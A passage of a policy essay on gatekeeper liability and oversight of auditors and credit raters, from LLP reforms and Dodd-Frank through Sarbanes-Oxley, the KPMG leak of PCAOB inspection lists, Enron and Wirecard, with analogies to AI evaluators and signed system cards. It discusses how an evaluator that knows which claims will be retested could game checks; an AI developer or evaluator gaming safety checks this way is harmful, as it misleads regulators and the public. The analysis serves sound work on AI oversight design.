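Lennox and Li illustrate the change from ordinary partnerships to limited liability partnerships (LLPs) with a firm that holds $50 million and loses a $150 million lawsuit. The partners lose the $50 million in either case. In an ordinary partnership, they can also lose up to $100 million of their personal wealth, while in an LLP only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk. The change could make audits better or worse. Partners have less reason to monitor their colleagues, but more reason to be careful themselves, because careful partners can now keep their personal wealth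 when a colleague is negligent.

Unlike the studies of the 1995 act, Lennox and Li's study has a comparison group. Of its 95 audit firms, 38 became limited liability partnerships (LLPs) and 57 did not. The firms carried out 392,987 audits between 1999 and 2008. After switching, the LLPs did not become significantly less likely to give a critical audit opinion, and their clients' accruals did not become significantly more aggressive. Clients did not seem to mind the switch, since the LLPs' market share did not change significantly and their fees rose by a statistically insignificant 1.2% relative to other firms. The estimate is precise enough to make a fall in fees of more than about 2% unlikely.

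The switch did affect which clients the firms took. The average firm that became an LLP got about 6% of its audit fees from publicly traded companies in the year before it switched. That share rose by 2.7 percentage points relative to firms that didn't switch. Public companies are riskier to audit because more people rely on their accounts, so limited liability apparently made auditors more willing to serve them. This fits the worry that heavy liability will drive gatekeepers away from the clients who most need checking.

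The finding on quality supports only limited conclusions. The reform removed partners' liability for each other's mistakes but left the firm's assets and the negligent partner's personal wealth exposed. The liability it removed had mattered only if a judgment exceeded what the firm and its insurers could pay. About 97% of the audits were of private companies, where few outsiders rely on the accounts, although the results were very similar for the 39 largest firms. Lennox and Li's measures of quality are also indirect, and none of them would capture a partner's failure to notice a well-hidden fraud.

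Another concern is that the firms chose whether to become LLPs. Larger firms and those with riskier clients were more likely to switch, and all 14 LLPs that answered a questionnaire said they did so to protect personal assets. Comparing each firm with its own past removes differences between firms that stay constant, but not those that change. For example, a growing firm might have become an LLP and hired better staff in the same year, and the better staff could have hidden a decline in care.

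Lennox and Li contrast their result with a study of Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004, which found that partnerships with unlimited liability gave critical opinions more often than limited liability corporations did. They suggest that the results may differ because incorporation protects even the negligent partner, or because China had weaker institutions to keep auditors honest. If the first explanation is right, capping the liability of an evaluator's firm might do little harm as long as the person who signs carelessly remains personally liable.

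### Credit raters after Dodd-Frank

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. The best-known division is between "investment grade" bonds and riskier "junk" bonds. After many highly rated mortgage securities defaulted in 2007 and 2008, Congress increased the agencies' liability in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010.

Rating agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protects unless the investor can prove scienter. Dodd-Frank instead let an investor start a lawsuit by alleging that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation, which made it harder for an agency to protect itself by not investigating. The act also let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

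*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examined 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. For a borrower with given finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Dodd-Frank Act as before it. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. The average fall in bond prices around a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the act to 0.65% after it, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Price reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

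Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that agencies became more defensive without becoming more accurate. An agency is likely to be punished for giving a high rating to a bond that defaults, but rarely for giving a low rating to a bond that pays. An evaluator that faced liability only for calling a dangerous model safe would have the same incentive to be too cautious, though its wish to keep the developer as a client would push it toward leniency.

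The evidence on false warnings is weaker than it seems. Most junk bonds don't default within any given year, so almost any general lowering of ratings will produce more "false warnings" by this definition. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default, but two years is still short. The data also could not show the main benefit Congress wanted, fewer missed failures, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, before or after the act.

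The study also depends heavily on its statistical adjustments. Without them, ratings improved after Dodd-Frank and false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%, because companies were recovering from the recession. The law applied to all the agencies at the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Dimitrov and colleagues also found that ratings became more conservative after the 2001 recession, before Dodd-Frank existed.

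The weaker response to downgrades is better evidence of lost information, and it did not appear after the 2001 recession. The effects were also much larger in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had little business. In those industries, the odds of a junk rating from Moody's or Standard & Poor's were 2.27 times as high after the act, while their ratings in other industries did not change significantly. Earlier research suggests that the two agencies protect their reputations more where they face less competition, so Dimitrov and colleagues think the new penalties made them more cautious in the industries where their reputations were most valuable to them. A general recovery from recession doesn't easily explain this difference between industries.

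*Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) also studied price reactions, but found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, with the effect depending on how complex the rated asset was. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) offers some evidence that the agencies' caution did harm. It found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment significantly compared with similar unrated companies. If those companies were sound, the caution protected the agencies but harmed the public. Dodd-Frank probably made corporate ratings more cautious, but its effect on their accuracy is unsettled.

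### The raters refuse to be named

Congress also tried to make rating agencies liable as experts, as auditors are. An SEC rule had exempted the agencies from this liability when companies included credit ratings in their offering documents, but Dodd-Frank repealed it. From July 22, 2010, a company needed an agency's written consent to include its rating, and an agency that consented would be liable for a false rating unless it proved a due-diligence defense.

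The agencies refused to consent. Companies could leave the ratings out of the documents for ordinary corporate bonds, but SEC rules required a rating in the documents for many asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as car loans. Without the agencies' consent, these securities could not legally be sold to the public.

Sales of asset-backed bonds stalled immediately. American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* recounts that Ford's finance company had to pull a planned sale of bonds backed by car loans after Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. On the day the law took effect, Meredith Cross, a senior SEC official, announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that for six months the SEC's staff would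 not recommend action against companies that left the required ratings out. Ford then went ahead with its sale.

On November 23, SEC staff noted in *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010) that the rating agencies were still unwilling to consent and that public offerings would be impossible without the exemption. The staff extended it "pending further notice." An industry group told American Banker that the whole public market for such securities would have closed in January without the extension.

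The rating agencies escaped this liability by declining to accept it. The attorney general of Massachusetts objected that the SEC was undermining a reform that Congress had just passed. More than eleven years later, in a January 2022 letter published by Americans for Financial Reform, ten organizations and individuals were still asking the SEC to reverse its position.

The rating agencies were in a strong position to refuse because there were only a few of them, they all refused together, and the market could not operate under the existing rules without their consent. Refusing also lost them little business, because they could go on selling ratings that investors read outside the offering documents. Auditors have accepted the same kind of liability for decades. A company can't offer shares to the public without audited accounts and its auditor's consent to use them, so an auditor who refuses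 loses the work.

AI evaluators would be more like the rating agencies if a law made them liable only for statements in a system card. Oster could refuse to appear in the card, still sell its tests to Larkfield, and let Larkfield describe the results to customers in private. If the law also barred Larkfield from releasing a model without Oster's signed opinion, Oster would have to accept the liability or give up the business. But with only a few competent evaluators, all of them might give it up. The regulator would then have to either hold back every new model or waive the rule, as the SEC did.

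## What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

After Enron and several other companies collapsed with false accounts, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the oversight of auditors, gave independent directors the power to hire them, and made executives certify their companies' reports. The Act mostly did not increase auditors' liability for their failures. It gave investors more time to sue for fraud, but they still generally had to prove scienter, and auditors still usually owed only their own share of the damages.

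The White House accord follows much the same pattern, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 studies of the act and concludes that financial reporting seems to have improved afterwards, but that the research on whether the act caused this is weak.

### Executives' signatures

Under section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no material misstatement or omission. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls, which must be designed to bring material information to them, and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses.

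Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. Executives must certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is willful.

Prosecutors have brought few cases over false certificates. The best known was against Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the hospital company whose auditor had received warnings about its accounting. Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified that he knew about the fraud, but his lawyers argued that they had hidden it from him. The jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Four years later, in a civil case with a lower standard of proof, a judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

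The certificate proved that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, which is the usual difficulty with scienter.

Certification may have worked even though there were few prosecutions. If the threat of prison made executives check their accounts, there would be fewer false certificates to prosecute. Studies of share prices are also inconclusive. Griffin and Lont (2005) found that investors reacted to certifications, while Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no reaction. Coates and Srinivasan think the methods differ too much to reconcile the results.

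Executives' risk of being sued doesn't seem to have risen much in the long run. Securities lawsuits became more common from 2002 to 2004, then fell back to their earlier level with no change in the law that could explain the fall. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, only 15 of 1,293 court decisions from 2002 to 2012 mentioned the act, and none held directors liable for breaching obligations the act had created.

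### Reports on internal controls

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. The United States has required public companies to have them since 1977. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley required managers to report on whether their controls work, and most companies to pay their auditor to check that report. A company may keep a weak control as long as it discloses the weakness.

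The best evidence on section 404 comes from *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010), which compares companies just above and just below a size cutoff. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance. Both groups went through the same crash and scandals. Their executives had to sign the same certificates, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from section 404 than from executives' personal liability.

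Filing a control report raised 2004 audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company in the study, worth roughly $135 million. Companies that had to comply also reported lower accruals, which Iliev interprets as more cautious accounting. When the SEC extended the delay for small companies, their share prices rose, suggesting investors thought compliance cost more than it was worth. Iliev concludes that the act reduced the market value of small companies on net.

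These results are weak evidence about large companies, for which a fee of half a million dollars is minor, and they come from the first year, when everyone was still learning. The largest companies spent an average of $5.9 million that year, according to a survey that Coates and Srinivasan cite, but costs fell quickly, particularly after regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007. Some companies also deliberately kept their market value below $75 million, so the cutoff did not divide companies entirely by chance.

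The control reports do contain useful information. Companies that disclosed weaknesses corrected their accounts more often and had more trouble with the SEC, and their share prices fell by about 1% on average when they disclosed them. But many weaknesses weren't reported in time. Rice and Weber (2011) found that only 32.4% of the companies they studied, all of which later had to make a material correction to their accounts, had previously reported a material weakness.

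Disclosing a weakness also seems to have hurt the people involved. Rice, Weber and Wu (2013) found that, among companies that later corrected their accounts, those that had disclosed a weakness beforehand were more likely to face class actions, SEC sanctions, or the replacement of their managers and auditors. This is probably because, as Coates and Srinivasan explain, managers who had reported nothing could plausibly claim they hadn't known. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that an AI developer that looks for problems creates evidence against itself.

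The SEC may soon cut back the auditor's role. In May 2026 it proposed changes under which about 81% of the domestic companies it analyzed would not need an auditor to check their control reports, according to a comment letter by the law professor Georgiev (2026).

### Consulting and audit committees

Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Consulting and other non-audit work made up almost 51% of what audit clients paid their auditors in 2002, but only about 21% by 2005. It is much less clear that audits improved as a result. Coates and Srinivasan cite five studies that found no effect of non-audit fees on the quality of financial reporting. The ban has also made the question harder to study, because few auditors with large consulting contracts remain to compare with the rest.

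The act also put an audit committee of only independent directors in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Companies whose committees are more independent tend to have better accounts, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to choose independent directors. In interviews, directors said the act had strengthened their committees. Mayhew and Pike found in the laboratory that auditors behaved better when investors hired them, which is a reason to expect some benefit, but an audit committee still works for the company rather than for outsiders. In AI, many of the people at risk from a false safety claim own no shares in the developer.

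### Inspecting the auditors

Before 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit, to set auditing standards and to inspect and discipline audit firms. The SEC appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be accountants, and fees on public companies and brokers pay for most of its work. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

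Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly those that look risky, and examine the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board publishes these findings but keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. Investors who sue an auditor generally can't obtain its communications with the board. Inspections therefore pressure auditors without adding much to what they might owe in court.

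*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that inspections matter. Companies came under the new regime at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, which makes it easier to separate the effect of inspections from that of other events. Investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. Because investors lose money when they trust bad numbers, their reaction is reasonable evidence that accounts became more reliable, although they could have been wrong.

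Inspections also seem to have driven some poor auditors away. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that 607 of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the act. The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the clients might fail. Hamdani's theory predicts that honest clients may leave a gatekeeper that faces heavy liability, but here the weaker gatekeepers left. But companies did not tend to change auditors after bad inspection reports, so the reports may not have helped them much in choosing one.

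Even inspected auditors missed large problems. Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on January 28, 2008, and failed on March 14. Desai, Rajgopal and Yu (2013) found that auditors showed no ability to predict which banks would run into trouble in the financial crisis, although investors betting against the banks did. Inspectors check whether an auditor followed the standards, and an auditor can do that without foreseeing a client's failure.

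### KPMG gets the inspection list

KPMG, one of the four biggest audit firms, found a way to improve its inspection results without improving its audits in general. A PCAOB employee who moved to KPMG in 2015 brought confidential inspection material. Another employee, still at the board and hoping to join KPMG, later leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. At the time, American auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling the audit file. Senior KPMG partners used that time to have some of the listed audits reviewed again.

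The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it and the firm told regulators. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

KPMG would hardly have taken this risk if inspections didn't matter to it, which is mildly encouraging. But a leak can make the results almost meaningless. Suppose that 40% of a firm's 500 audits are deficient, and the firm learns which 50 the inspectors will examine. Extra work on those 50 reduces their deficiency rate to 10%. The inspectors then report that the rate has fallen from 40% to 10%, when across all 500 audits it has fallen only to 37%.

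The same thing could happen if a regulator rechecked AI evaluators' work, because an evaluator that knew which claims the regulator would retest could check only those properly. The regulator would have to keep its selection secret until the evaluator had signed and sealed its file, and the regulator's staff should probably have to wait before taking a job with a firm they had inspected.

### The 2025 inspection results

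Deficiency rates have fallen sharply. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
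| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry group, counts only one corrected set of accounts linked to the 312 audits that inspectors examined at these six firms. This number may rise because corrections can take years.

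Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects instead that the regulator has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a combined Big Four rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%, and that the fall is far too large to be chance.

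An audit firm can ask the board to remove a finding from a draft report and can then appeal to the SEC. Kramer notes that the board finished this year's four reports on dates up to nine weeks apart, whereas last year's all had the same date. Ernst & Young's report, which shows the largest improvement, came last. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer admits that he is speculating, and the public can't check directly because the process is confidential by law. But he points out that audit firms may discuss their findings with their clients' audit committees, and he thinks Congress could also demand answers.

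Inspection results for two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved a lot, so the largest firms were not the only ones to benefit, but a generally more lenient inspector would produce the same pattern. Inspectors were evidently still willing to criticize some auditors, since they found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). It's hard to tell better auditing from softer inspecting without a second team to repeat a sample of inspections, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

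The board is weaker than it was. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. The board's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

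The PCAOB's new leaders have started redesigning inspections. They have also proposed no longer requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But the board is still taking on new work. In November it created five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

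Congress had tried to protect the board from this kind of pressure by funding it through fees instead of the federal budget and allowing the SEC to remove members only for misconduct. But the SEC has always had to approve the board's budget, and the Supreme Court struck down the limit on removals in 2010. A regulator that licenses AI evaluators would face similar pressure from developers with far more money than audit firms, and independent funding alone would not be enough to protect it.

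### How much did personal liability contribute?

Accounting did improve in several ways after 2002. Managers relied less on accruals to make their profits look better, a practice that had been growing since 1987. Companies corrected their accounts much more often at first, probably because people were looking harder for errors, and then much less often. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that the share of exposed corporate frauds that auditors had brought to light rose from 6% to 24%.

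Researchers cannot easily credit any of this to executives' fear of prison because so much else changed at the same time. Investors had just lost large sums and were examining accounts more closely. Other auditors had seen Arthur Andersen collapse and knew the same could happen to them. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules, and the SEC received more money and pursued larger companies. All of these changes affected almost every large company, so researchers have no good comparison group.

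Accrual manipulation began to fall around August 2002, when executives had to start certifying reports, two years before the first companies had to comply with section 404. This timing slightly supports certification as a cause, but the crash and Andersen's collapse happened around then too. The two most convincing studies, by Iliev and by Gipper and colleagues, found effects of control reports and inspections, neither of which depends on sending an executive to prison. On this evidence, checking deserves more credit than certification, though certification may have made executives take the checking more seriously.

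Part of the improvement was only a change of method. Managers manipulated accruals less, but they relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending, to reach their profit targets. This is legal and harder for an auditor to object to, but it can damage the business. Similarly, an AI developer that could no longer safely misreport a test might decide not to run it, which is another reason for the law to require some tests.

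### A signed certificate for a system card

Suppose a law required Larkfield's chief executive to sign Larkfield-3's system card. Her signature under "the model is below our danger threshold" would achieve little, because she could say, perhaps truthfully, that her staff had told her so. The equivalent signature in accounting works better because it refers to detailed standards, a system of controls and a large body of records.

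| What the signature relies on | Company accounts | System card |
|---|---|---|
| A defined claim | The accounts fairly present the company's finances and results | The released version scored below stated limits on named tests, under stated conditions |
| Internal controls | Procedures that bring transactions and errors to the executives' attention | Procedures that bring test results, incidents and evaluators' objections to the signer's attention |
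| A record to check | Ledgers, contracts and bank statements | The saved model, run logs, grading code and access terms |
| An outside check | An audit, with inspections of the auditor | A retest or audit, with inspections of the evaluator |

The claim should consist of facts as far as possible, as with any mandatory safety report. Larkfield's chief executive might certify that staff tested the released model between March 1 and March 20 with its safeguards off, that it scored 31% on a named biology test against a limit of 40%, and that Oster had two days of access with the safeguards on and saw no in-house results. A second tester can check the score, and emails and access logs can confirm the rest.

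Required controls make it harder for executives to escape liability by claiming ignorance. Prosecutors could not prove that Scrushy knew about the fraud. If the law makes an executive responsible for having a working procedure for finding out, checking whether she had one is easier than proving what she knew. At Larkfield, such a procedure could have sent every evaluator's memo to the signer and the board committee. The chief executive would then have seen Oster's two-day limit before signing and could not easily have claimed ignorance afterwards.

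Anthropic's known errors suggest other controls. One is to compare the grading described in the card with the grading code used in the runs, a check that could have caught the BenchCAD mistake. Automatic alerts could report when a test model reaches the open internet or when a filter is off. The alerts would need to run separately from the systems they monitor, because the setting that disabled the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms also disabled the logs.

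Larkfield would have to keep its records long enough for someone to use them. These would include the exact model it tested, any version it tested without safeguards, the logs, and the drafts of the card. A model with its safeguards removed is dangerous, so it would need tight security, and inspectors might have to test it on Larkfield's premises.

Cost is unlikely to be a serious objection for the largest developers. Section 404 added $528,000 to small companies' audit fees, which is about 0.1% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California counts a developer as large. The controls would cost more than the audit, and nobody has good figures for AI, but these companies already spend heavily on testing.

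Getting executives to report weak controls honestly would be harder, given how companies that did so fared under section 404. A law could treat prompt disclosure of a weakness as evidence of reasonable care, and treat failure to report one that a proper review would have found as evidence against reasonable care. Larkfield's chief executive would then be safer disclosing that Oster had only two days than leaving it out.

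## Captured auditors and certifiers: fee studies and case histories

A signed system card would still depend on an outside check, usually by someone the developer chooses and pays. The Gujarat experiment showed that changing this arrangement can make auditors more honest. Researchers studying ordinary markets can't assign clients at random, but they can estimate how much fees influence auditors' judgments.

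### Consulting fees

In 2001, American companies began disclosing how much they paid their auditors for consulting and other non-audit work. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first disclosures and found that companies that bought more non-audit work had larger discretionary accruals, which are accruals that ordinary business doesn't explain. These companies were also more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign that managers have adjusted the numbers. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller discretionary accruals and were less likely to just meet or narrowly beat forecasts.

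Investors seemed to share the concern, at least slightly. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, companies that disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse than their peers on the stock market that day, though the researchers called this only "modest evidence."

The main difficulty is that a company in a big expansion may both buy a lot of consulting and have unusual accruals, even if its auditor isn't lenient. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted for companies' financial performance and found no systematic evidence that consulting fees made auditors more lenient. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that distressed companies that bought more consulting were no less likely to get a going-concern warning. Coates and Srinivasan cite five similar results, and taken together the evidence is mostly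 against a large effect.

But these studies compare companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors with companies that bought little, and nearly all the companies in both groups also paid for the audit. If the audit fee alone makes auditors lenient, both groups benefit and the comparison can't detect it. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on consulting left that fee in place. Testing whether it matters who pays for the verdict requires a market where the payer changed.

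### When the borrower pays for the rating

Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974.

While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a change in the economy can't easily explain the result.

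It is unclear whether the ratings became less accurate, because Standard & Poor's may have been too strict when investors paid. The best reason to suspect bias is that its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Charging investors does not fully remove the conflict of interest, because investors who already own a bond may also want a particular rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings tended to favor their client's position, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

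Bias can also build up over time. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Bond buyers seemed to notice, since they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds. This supports limiting how many years an evaluator can serve one AI developer, though a new evaluator would have to spend months learning how the developer's systems work.

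### More competition, worse ratings

A natural response to lenient gatekeepers is to license more of them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether this works using the growth of Fitch, long a distant third behind Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

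Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less informative to investors. In one estimate, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch was strong. This makes it less plausible that Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict, which also wouldn't explain why ratings rose. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which is R in the earlier formula. This explanation also fits Dimitrov and colleagues' finding that the agencies became more cautious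 after Dodd-Frank mainly where Fitch was weak.

It is hard to decide how many AI evaluators to license. A regulator with only three will hesitate to close one, but if thirty compete for a handful of developers, each has a reason to be the easiest to deal with. Gujarat avoided this competition because plants couldn't choose their auditors.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Even an unbiased auditor may not be the one who finds the fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied the reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 articles on each of 216 cases to identify who first revealed the fraud. In about a third of the cases, it was the company's own management or board. The table shows who revealed the other 152, using figures from the paper's 2009 draft.

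| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Information mostly from inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Yes |
| Short sellers (investors betting against the company) | 14.5% | No |
| Stock analysts | 14% | No |
| Journalists | 13% | No |
| Industry regulators | 13% | No |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Yes |
| SEC | 7% | No |
| Others, including shareholders and their lawyers | About 11% | No |

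Auditors did worse than journalists at exposing fraud, even though journalists had no right to see the books. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to the frauds with the largest settlements and fines, auditors' share of the frauds exposed fell to 7% and journalists' rose to 24%.

Auditors had a good reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14–15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way and 5% of auditors in general. Suppose that exposing Larkfield would raise Oster's chance of losing a $2 million annual fee from 15% to 50%. That costs Oster an average of $700,000 in the first year alone. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that auditors who spoke up won more business elsewhere, so reputation didn't make up the difference. (Some of these auditors may have resigned rather than been fired.)

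Employees who exposed fraud also suffered for it. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. But some had a financial reason to speak, because under the False Claims Act a person who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% elsewhere. For many others, the more important benefit was avoiding legal liability for taking part in the fraud. This is one of the few signs in this research that personal liability gets people to tell the truth, and it concerns employees rather than gatekeepers.

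The table undercounts auditors who do their job well, because when an auditor makes a client correct its accounts before publication, there is no fraud left to expose.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew a good deal about this. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive accounting and the finance chief's conflict of interest, and decided to keep the company on. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at the firm, had objected to some of Enron's accounting methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

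Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The partners at the February meeting thought the total could reach $100 million a year. Andersen's exposure to liability, meanwhile, was weaker after the 1995 Reform Act. In June 2001 it paid the SEC a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, equal to about seven weeks of Enron's fees. Dyck and colleagues note that Andersen later promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended in that case.

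Andersen eventually lost far more than these sums, though little of the loss was damages. Its staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in June 2002. It stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Investors recovered about $7.2 billion over Enron, mostly from banks, and Andersen contributed $72.5 million of that, or about 1%.

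Coffee's point about individual partners explains Andersen's conduct better than Judge Easterbrook's reasoning that no audit firm would risk its reputation for one client's fees. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so taking that risk was plainly a terrible decision for the firm as a whole. Losing Enron would have done Andersen little harm, but it would have been disastrous for the Houston partner who ran the audit.

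*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) cites studies that found Andersen's clients were no more likely to have to correct their accounts than other firms' clients. If that's right, the other big firms had similar weaknesses and were luckier than Andersen.

### EY and Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020, when about €1.9 billion it claimed to hold turned out not to exist. Ernst & Young (EY) had audited it since 2009 and approved its accounts for 2014 to 2018.

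According to *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), EY told Wirecard on March 16, 2017 that the company had not properly proved revenue booked in 2015 and 2016, and that this could lead to a qualified audit opinion. EY repeated the warning on March 29, then gave Wirecard a clean opinion on April 5. A parliamentary inquiry later said it could not understand how EY had reached that opinion from the documents available.

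While auditing Wirecard, EY also ran a forensic investigation, called Project Ring, into the company's suspicious acquisitions in India. The investigation began in 2016 and ended in 2018 because Wirecard's management wanted it to. The same managers were therefore paying EY both to audit the accounts and to investigate a matter that could undermine those accounts.

German law at the time capped a careless auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million per audit, unless the breach was intentional. Investors, who were not EY's clients, generally had to show something close to intent or recklessness. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later sought €1.5 billion in damages from EY, nearly 400 times the cap. Germany raised the cap in 2021 and removed it for gross negligence in audits of listed companies.

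EY has so far had to pay little compared with the losses. The audit regulator fined it €500,000 in 2023, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for two years. The December 2025 judgment gave the administrator access to EY's files for 2016 to 2019 but dismissed his claims to the 2014 and 2015 files as too late. It did not decide whether EY owes anything.

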